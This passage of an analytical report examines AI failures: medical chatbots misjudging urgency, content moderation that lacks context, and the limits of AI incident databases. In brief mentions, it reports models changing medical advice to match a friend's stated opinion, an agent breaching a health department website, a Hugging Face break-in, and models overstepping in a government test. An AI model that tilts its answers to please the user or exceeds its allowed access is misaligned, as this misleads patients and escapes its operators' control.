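| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Rated too low** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The scoring made the free-text answers look worse than they were. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his blood sugar and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The models used to classify the answers scored this advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed 23 sampled answers considered 20 of them safe, and also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency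 department.

This is good evidence that 52% is not a general error rate for medical chatbots, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. Conditional advice is also hard to follow, because the patient must take the measurement, understand it and act on it. Bean's participants often failed at the simpler task of picking out the right suggestion, so a plan that a doctor considers safe may be less safe when a frightened patient has to follow it.

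The problem also persists in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 answers per model to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 8% of its 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. No patients took part, so the results do not show whether people now benefit more from these models than Bean's participants did.

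### Typing errors, tone and a friend's opinion

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether a model's medical advice changes when patients describe the same symptoms differently (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025, *The Medium is the Message*). They took 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed each message in nine ways that were meant to leave the medical facts alone, such as adding typing errors or making the writer sound unsure or dramatic. Four models answered each original and altered message three times.

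A model may give different answers to the same message, so the researchers measured how much more the advice changed than it did when they repeated the same message. The table shows these increases, in percentage points, for advice on whether the patient could manage at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.8 |
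| Unsure, anxious wording | +9.8 | +2.3 |
| Dramatic, informal wording | +12.9 | +5.9 |

Typing errors mostly made the advice less consistent, whereas dramatic wording more often led to advice that would deprive patients of care they needed. Some changes also affected women more than men. After the researchers added stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

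These figures need some caution because a small language model, Llama-3-8B, both rewrote the messages to sound unsure or dramatic and classified the answers. The researchers checked its work by hand, but a rewrite can still alter the medical content slightly. A patient who is unsure whether he has chest pain has arguably given the doctor different information from one who is certain. The four models tested, including GPT-4, are also old by now. Comparing models with doctors helps with the problem of altered content, because doctors would respond to a real change too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or style of writing varied.

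Other people's opinions can also sway a model. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to half of their messages. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the share of ChatGPT Health's answers that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, but this does not mean that changes became 11.7 times as common. Of the 32 answers that changed after such a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. In clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

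*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) had earlier found a similar problem in GPT-4o, which coped fairly well with missing information but became less accurate when a message forcefully stated someone else's opinion. Training that rewards agreeable answers could contribute to this, though neither study tested the cause. Making chatbots ignore relatives altogether would be a poor remedy, since relatives may have noticed something the patient has not.

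### The same model in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o seemed to help clinicians in Nairobi, although it had not helped Bean's participants. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, provide most primary care in Kenya. About half of the clinicians in the study had AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their records during the visit.

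AI Consult works in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends everything written so far to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal with a reason. The clinician can choose whether to read a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Penda instructed the model to return a red signal when vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, are missing. The tool therefore prompts the clinician for missing facts, which Bean's chatbots often failed to do with the public.

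Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%. During the study, the share of visits with an initial red signal fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the errors that triggered it.

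The study does not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers judged errors from the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes instead of better care. The researchers work for Penda and OpenAI, which both have an interest in a good result. Still, a large study in working clinics is better evidence of practical benefit than an exam score.

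The benefit also depended on how Penda deployed the tool. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The effect grew after Penda redesigned it to run automatically and then actively encouraged clinicians to use it.

### Understanding, interface or user knowledge

These results may occur because the model misinterprets the case, the chat interface fails to draw out facts and present advice clearly, or the user knows too little medicine to describe symptoms and judge the reply.

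The models' poor understanding explains some of the errors. ChatGPT Health had all the information it needed when it told a man with ketoacidosis to wait at home for an appointment, and typing errors changed a model's advice in tests without users. But poor understanding can't be the main reason Bean's participants failed to name conditions, because the models named a relevant one about 95% of the time when given the full scenario.

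User knowledge also matters. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

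Bean and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate the effect of the user from that of the interface. They replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o, told them to act as patients without medical knowledge, and had them consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, which suggests that the user matters. They still did far worse than the models alone, which suggests that a conversation loses information even when the user is articulate and patient. The simulation is only a rough guide, since GPT-4o retains its medical knowledge while playing the role, and the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not the ones that were hard for people.

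A better experiment would keep the model and scenarios the same, randomly assign people to different versions of the consultation, and change one thing at a time.

| Change | What a large improvement would point to |
|---|---|
| Researchers add the facts that the user left out | Users' incomplete descriptions |
| The chatbot must ask a fixed set of questions before it advises | An interface that doesn't ask enough |
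| The chatbot ends with one clear recommendation | An interface that presents advice badly |
| Nurses use the chatbot in place of the public | Users' lack of medical knowledge |

If users still often chose the wrong level of care after the first change, and they had followed the chatbot's advice, the likely cause would be the model's understanding. The researchers would have to record both the chatbot's recommendation and the user's decision, because a single score for the final answer doesn't show whether the chatbot gave bad advice or the user ignored good advice.

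Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared a questionnaire and a chat interface that both used the same medical reasoning software. But the study was observational, so different kinds of people may have used the two versions, and some of its authors work for Infermedica, which makes such tools. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing patients' answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions in a test without a human user. That would be a cheap way to test whether chatbots ask for the right facts, but it would leave out the person who has to read the advice and decide whether to go to hospital.

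## Content moderation that sees the image or word but not its setting

Software that screens photographs for illegal content often has only the picture. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem, and a nurse asked for the pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. It also reported him to the national centre that passes such cases to the police.

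The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) calls the father Mark and describes a second man, Cassio in Houston, who had the same experience a day later. Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. The San Francisco investigator concluded that "no crime occurred", and Houston police cleared Cassio after he showed them his messages to the paediatrician. Google restored neither account and said it stood by its decisions. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but the police findings leave little doubt that both accusations were wrong.

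### Known images and new ones

Platforms look for abuse images in two ways. The older one is hash matching, which Microsoft's PhotoDNA made widely available in 2009. The software turns each known abuse image $k$ into a short code, $h(k)$, designed to change little if somebody crops or recompresses the picture. It flags an upload $x$ if

$$d(h(x),\,h(k)) \le t$$

for any $k$ on the list, where $d$ is the difference between two codes and $t$ is a small tolerance. A match means that the upload is almost certainly a copy of a picture already identified as abuse, so the uploader's reasons rarely matter. A photograph taken this morning isn't on the list and could match only through a freak coincidence.

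For the same reason, hash matching can't find new victims. In 2018 Google developed a classifier that learns from examples what abuse images look like. It can score pictures nobody has seen before, which means it can also misread them.

A Google moderator would have checked the fathers' photographs before the company reported them. But the moderator saw the same pictures as the software, and they did not show why a parent had taken them. Google's head of child safety operations said that its reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs.

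### The error that no classifier can avoid

Suppose a platform meets the same input 1,000 times, and it is a violation in 800 of those settings and harmless in 200. (The numbers are invented.) A classifier that receives only the input can't tell the cases apart, as with the joking and serious death threats described earlier. If it removes the input with probability $q$, its error rate is

$$0.8(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.8 - 0.6q$$

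which is lowest when $q = 1$. The best it can do is remove everything and be wrong 20% of the time. More generally, if a share $\eta(x)$ of the cases with input $x$ are violations, no classifier can have an error rate below

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\min(\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x))]$$

which statisticians call the Bayes error. More examples of the same input can't reduce it, but more context can.

Suppose the software can also check whether the user sent the picture to a clinic, which is true of 150 of the harmless cases and 20 of the violations. If it removes only pictures not sent to a clinic, it wrongly removes 50 and misses 20, for an error rate of 7%. The improvement would shrink if abusers discovered that they could prevent a picture's removal by sending it to a clinic.

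No two photographs are identical pixel for pixel, so for images the limit applies to pictures that contain no usable clue to their purpose, and only when the decision is based on the picture alone. A classifier can still pass a case to a person, but this gets around the limit only if that person can find out more than the picture shows.

### The same words from different people

The exact same text message can be sent in different settings. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may be grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but not if an older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present. The researchers know of no public test set for grooming, coercion or scams that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message.

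Moderation systems also make errors when the sentence alone is enough to judge its meaning. "We fought hard for queer rights" is plainly not an insult, though it contains a word that can be one. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors, two of them commercial, on harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself. The detectors classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, yet they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. More examples of such uses could help, because the sentence itself shows that the word is not meant as an insult.

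Moderation models also misjudge dialect, a problem that starts with the labels in their training data. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English or by people who identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. Annotators often don't know who wrote a tweet or for whom. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect.

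*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's dialect or race can backfire by reinforcing their prejudices. Annotators' ratings also vary with their existing beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

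Developers can remove part of the dialect gap without extra context. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic language while suppressing signals of dialect. It produced substantially fewer false positives on African American English and detected hate speech almost as well as before. Much of that gap was therefore avoidable, unlike the 20% in the example above.

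### Arabic, Hebrew and a single word

The consultancy BSR found several of these problems when it reviewed how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderated content during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta had commissioned the review and published it in September 2022. Relative to the number of speakers, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content. It also appears to have left up more Hebrew posts that broke its rules, because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

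BSR judged that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common, and the training labels came from human reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Another error involved no learned system. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US government sanctions list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and Meta then hid #AlAqsa from search results. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

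BSR found no intentional bias. Even with access to internal data, it couldn't determine how much of the gap came from worse moderation, because nobody knew how often posts in each language broke the rules. Lawfare reports that Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four more in part.

Sometimes the rule itself excludes context. Meta used to remove every post that used "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr", for a person on its list of dangerous individuals. The word is also a name, can describe someone who died in an accident or a natural disaster, and appears in news reports and academic discussion. Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its moderation, that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other. Even a perfectly accurate classifier or a fluent Arabic speaker would have wrongly removed the same posts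 by following this rule.

The Oversight Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion on Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, called the ban disproportionate. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, meaning a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Meta ended the blanket ban that summer, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Meta removes ban on word 'shaheed'* (2024). Under the new rule, whether a post using the word is removed also depends on the rest of the post.

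### Language models as moderators

Language models can consider a whole post and, if the platform supplies it, the conversation around it. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a Financial Times report that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than its reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The error figure is an average, so the models could still make many more errors than reviewers on posts in one dialect. Some employees have warned that the change is happening too fast.

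Independent evidence suggests that such gaps persist. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, language models trained to flag unsafe text. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew.

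They also found that if a company reports only false positives, a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst. For instance, a system that flags nothing in Tagalog never wrongly removes a Tagalog post, but it also leaves up every abusive one.

Two of the three authors work for an online safety company, and they have not yet tested whether their preferred approach, judging a message by what it does, would work better. But their results are a good reason to be careful with claims about how many languages a system covers. Meta (2026) says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to slang and cultural nuance. A system can work in a language and still moderate it much less well than a native speaker would. One guard model covers 119 languages, but developers train such models largely on machine translations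 of English examples, which are unlikely to contain many local insults or jokes.

### Suspended accounts and appeals

When a platform closes an account, the user can lose years of messages and photographs, and sometimes a business. More than 500 people told the BBC in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them, many for supposed child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of Ryan, a former London teacher. A human moderator apparently upheld his ban in June. Instagram apologised and restored his account in late July, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. Meta often reversed bans that the BBC raised, which suggests they were mistakes or at least hard to defend. The company denied there was a wider problem.

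Similar complaints reached the Oversight Board when it considered its first case about a permanently disabled account. The Board agreed with Meta's ban because the user had threatened a journalist. But the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes more than 750 public comments, largely from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many believed that software had also decided their appeals.

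One Canadian user told CBC News that Meta rejected her appeal within minutes and never said which rule she had broken, according to TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of memories belonging to one woman*. Nobody has established that her ban was a mistake, and without a stated reason it is hard for her to show that it was. European law requires platforms to give a clear and specific reason. The German article *Metas Willkür unterworfen* reports that queer, migrant and arts groups in Germany received only vague reasons, though Meta says it complies with the law.

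These reports come from people who chose to complain, so they don't give an error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that would allow up to 200 million mistakes. Because the figure is a share of all items, like a count of false alerts per face scanned, it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. It also doesn't cover banned accounts.

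Some moderation mistakes are reactions to how an account behaves rather than what it posts. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that a Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A burst of activity is normal for a protest group during a protest, though it may be suspicious on most other days. The next day the spokesman said instead that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts and had wrongly taken the account down.

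In Brazil that month, Meta promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a guarantee ordinary users do not have. The promise followed an accusation by President Lula's campaign that the company was restricting his posts.

### Why platforms automate anyway

People could not review everything, because 200 billion items a quarter, at ten seconds each, would take more than a million full-time reviewers. Automation also spares some reviewers from looking at graphic violence and abuse all day, and it can stop a scam before the victim pays.

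Software sometimes has more context than a person would. In an example from Meta, somebody logged in to an account from a new location, then changed the password and profile. Each step would look harmless to a reviewer, but the system identified the combination as a takeover. Meta also says that in early tests its newer systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose to report.

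The strongest argument for the kind of classifier that caught Mark is that it can find a child whom no police force knows about. In 2021, the US reporting centre alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims, though that total included Mark's and Cassio's sons. Meta's platforms alone sent the centre over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. If one in 1,000 were mistaken, over 2,600 reports would be false in those three months, but abandoning the search would leave far more children at risk.

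### The privacy cost of context

Reducing such mistakes requires more information, much of it private. To investigate Mark, the police asked for his internet searches, location history, messages and every file he had stored with Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that Google employees had also looked through his whole collection of family photographs.

That search made matters worse for Mark. Google told The New York Times that it had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. The reviewers had more images, but they still didn't know the circumstances in which any of them were taken.

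Asking the user is less intrusive because he can choose what to disclose. The Oversight Board recommends letting people give written reasons when they appeal and prioritizing borderline cases for human review. An abuser could lie, or destroy evidence if questioned too early, but a company can preserve and report the files immediately, then wait for the police before closing the account permanently. A reviewer can also check a doctor's message, as the Houston detective did. Google had Mark's explanation from his first appeal and later received the police report clearing him, but still refused to restore his account.

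## How often these failures occur and how well they are recorded

The public learned from a newspaper about the two fathers whom Google reported. Most public records of AI failures consist of such news stories, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

### What the public records count

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit collection that opened in November 2020, is modeled on accident records from aviation and road traffic. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), the database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. It records harms that might happen but haven't separately, as "issues". Several reports can describe one incident, and the researchers' copy of the data had 3,805 reports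 on 815 incidents.

A single incident can involve a little harm or a lot. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and this counts as one incident, as does a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter in Chicago. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in April and May 2026 share a single entry, although Waymo described 13 cars on three days in its filing.

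*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents automatically. A news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An incident with three articles is therefore recorded as a hazard if two of them read like hazards. The system adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage will probably become a separate entry, so a long-running story can be counted more than once.

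The "hazard" category is very broad. Of the first 17 entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 3 December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were only warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction and one from the Greek prime minister to an audience of students. The automatic labels can also contradict the summaries beside them. In November, the monitor's summary of a police warning from Hyderabad said that attacks had caused "significant financial fraud", but the entry was labelled a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

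MIT runs two projects that are easy to confuse with these. Its risk repository lists dangers that researchers have written about rather than actual incidents. Its incident tracker uses language models to classify AIID reports in five ways, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). This makes the AIID easier to analyse but adds no independent evidence. MIT was still running a pilot to check whether the models classify incidents as consistently as experts do.

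### The latest totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly number was below 100 until 2022. The OECD's count, which covers more languages and outlets, reached 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. With hazards included, its running total rose from about 18,935 on 12 November 2026 to about 19,565 on 3 December, or about 30 a day.

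None of these records sorts incidents by the four kinds of failure. Hoffmann came closest by classifying a random sample of 200 AIID incidents by how the harm arose. She attributed 89 of them (about 45%) to AI failures, a category that combines errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. Another 48 involved deliberate harm, but she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

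Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 by theme.

| Theme | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
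| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The scams, political influence and sexual images make up 43% of the total and are mostly deliberate, so they fall outside the four kinds of accident. Hiring software belongs in the last and smallest row, though it can affect thousands of applicants in one decision.

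### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities. If $N$ is the number of times people use AI systems, $r$ the share of uses that cause harm, and $c$ the share of harmful uses that end up in the database, then

$$\text{recorded incidents} = N \times r \times c$$

Here is an invented example in which the systems become twice as safe.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
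|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful uses per million | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful uses | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 10% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **50** | **150** |

The count triples while the risk per use halves. Neither the AIID nor the OECD measures $N$, and $c$ changes for reasons unrelated to safety.

Kosovo shows how much $c$ can change. Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around the country's election and searched its local press for earlier cases. As a result, Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, accounts for 14 of the 25 new incidents of political influence. The search was worthwhile because it recorded cases that foreign media had ignored, but Atherton warns against reading such clusters as frequencies. Because of the search, the 148 incidents also can't be compared directly with the 108 that Atherton reported for November 2025 to January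 2026.

Trends over time are also hard to measure. An alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 was not added to the AIID until 2026. Stanford HAI notes that the yearly totals keep changing as editors add older cases, so the figure for 2025 isn't final. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries, so any trend across that date is doubtful until it finishes.

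The OECD also states that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a reason to be less alarmed by the totals, but the number of news articles is a poor measure of how much AI is used. More stories about AI companies' share prices, for example, would lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

Surveys of companies do not depend on journalists. In one that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This rise suggests that incidents are increasing, even though the share of organisations reporting them was stable. However, it is based on a small part of the sample, and both results leave out incidents that firms did not notice.

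The total number of harmful events has very probably risen, because use of AI systems has grown enormously and their safety probably hasn't improved fast enough to offset that growth. The records don't show whether the average use has become more or less dangerous.

### Failures that make no news

The share of failures that gets recorded also varies by type. Suppose that in one year robot taxis cause 100 crashes and hiring software unfairly ranks 10,000 applicants too low. If 80% of the crashes and 0.1% of the rankings reach a database, it will contain 80 crashes and 10 rankings. Crashes would appear eight times as common as unfair rankings, when they are actually a hundredth as common. Unfair rankings are hard to detect because rejected applicants see only a standard email, and even those who suspect a problem can't compare their scores with anyone else's.

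Hoffmann expects the AIID to underrepresent undramatic harm for this reason. She describes ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire, which Chicago's police introduced in 2016. An evaluation published in 2024 found that it had doubled the number of times officers were sent to suspected shootings, to about 70 a day. Officers therefore took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. Those callers could not have known that a ShotSpotter alert elsewhere in the city was the reason, and it took a statistical study to find the harm.

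In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) found that 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents were silent, meaning that they came to light only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and at least one of the categories is silent by definition, which raises the figure. Bajaj also counts the British Post Office's Horizon software as an AI failure, although it was an ordinary accounting program. More importantly, the sample includes only incidents that eventually became public. It leaves out failures that nobody ever discovered, so the true share of silent failures could be much higher than 53%.

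Tests during development don't fill this gap. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5 over five rounds of testing, but accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 and so did not reveal the decline. Developers also publish few comparable results on fairness and security. Stanford HAI found that, of seven leading models, most had published results on the same capability tests, but only one, Claude Opus 4.5, had published results on more than two of the responsible AI tests.

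### What mandatory reporting adds

In the United States, a Standing General Order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and cars with driver-assistance systems, so the record of these crashes doesn't depend on press coverage. The low-speed Waymo collision in Austin, for example, would be unlikely to make the national news, but a company still had to report it.

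Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why even these reports don't give a crash rate. The reports record crashes but not miles driven, so a company that drives ten times as far will normally report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Several companies may report the same crash, and early reports can be incomplete or unverified. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data can also learn of even minor collisions, while another may depend on customer complaints, so the better-informed company can look more dangerous.

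Failures without a crash, such as Waymo's school-bus violations, became official records through defect recalls, another product of compulsory reporting.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include breaches of fundamental rights, so the requirement could cover discrimination as well as physical accidents. But a provider can report a discriminatory pattern only if somebody looks for it. Australia plans a similar requirement. According to the OECD monitor's machine-written summary, the government announced an AI regulator in November 2026 that will require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

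Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting compulsory, mainly because the AIID often lacks basic facts about the system involved. This is a good argument even if the reports can never be used to calculate a failure rate, because investigators could learn which model a company used, who had checked it and what changed before the failure. News stories seldom include these details.

### Whether more capable systems do more harm

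Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability. Many AI rules treat a model's computing power as a sign of danger, and she argues that they will miss careless uses of simple systems. The hospital risk score and the police face search support her argument, since both did one narrow job without needing a frontier model.

The conclusion uses the word "correlates", but Hoffmann doesn't calculate a correlation and instead presents many cases of harm from single-purpose systems. Calculating one would require the harm per use for systems of different capability, which again depends on the missing count of uses. A simple system in thousands of hospitals may produce more incidents than a powerful one in a laboratory just because more people encounter it.

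The incidents of 2026 qualify her finding but don't overturn it. A much weaker model could not have carried out the Hugging Face break-in, however badly its owners supervised it, and only two of the seven models in the British government's test overstepped. Yet agents and cybersecurity account for only 11 of the AIID's 148 new incidents, or 7%, though Atherton notes that several agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff. Capability still seems a poor predictor of how many incidents will occur, but it increasingly limits how serious the worst ones can be. A law that covered only the most powerful models would miss most of the recorded harm, but lawmakers who ignored capability would do little to address attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

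### What a usable rate needs

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and both counts must come from the same set of uses. For cars, this means miles on the same kinds of road, and for a hiring test, it means applications to the same jobs. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone comparing deployed systems should first write down what counts as a failure, which uses are included, under what conditions they took place and who collected the data. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by redefining failure or moving its cars to easier streets.

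Rare failures require a great many uses. If a system has had no failures in $n$ uses, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles. Establishing the same limit for a group that accounts for 5% of uses takes 20 times as many uses in total. It also requires a record of who belongs to the group, which was often missing at pymetrics.

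Usually only the operator has the information needed to calculate a failure rate. Lin and colleagues point to an analysis of 7.14 million Waymo miles without a human driver, which was possible because the company knew its mileage. The operator also has an interest in the result, so independent researchers need access on terms like those pymetrics accepted, which gave the company no veto over the findings.

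For common failures, a random sample is better than waiting for complaints. If a company makes 10 million automated decisions a year and independent reviewers find 40 mistakes in a random sample of 2,000, the estimated error rate is 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. If the reviewers can establish the right answer, they will find inconspicuous mistakes as readily as dramatic ones. But a sample of this size would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million decisions, so incident reports are still essential for finding failures that rare.
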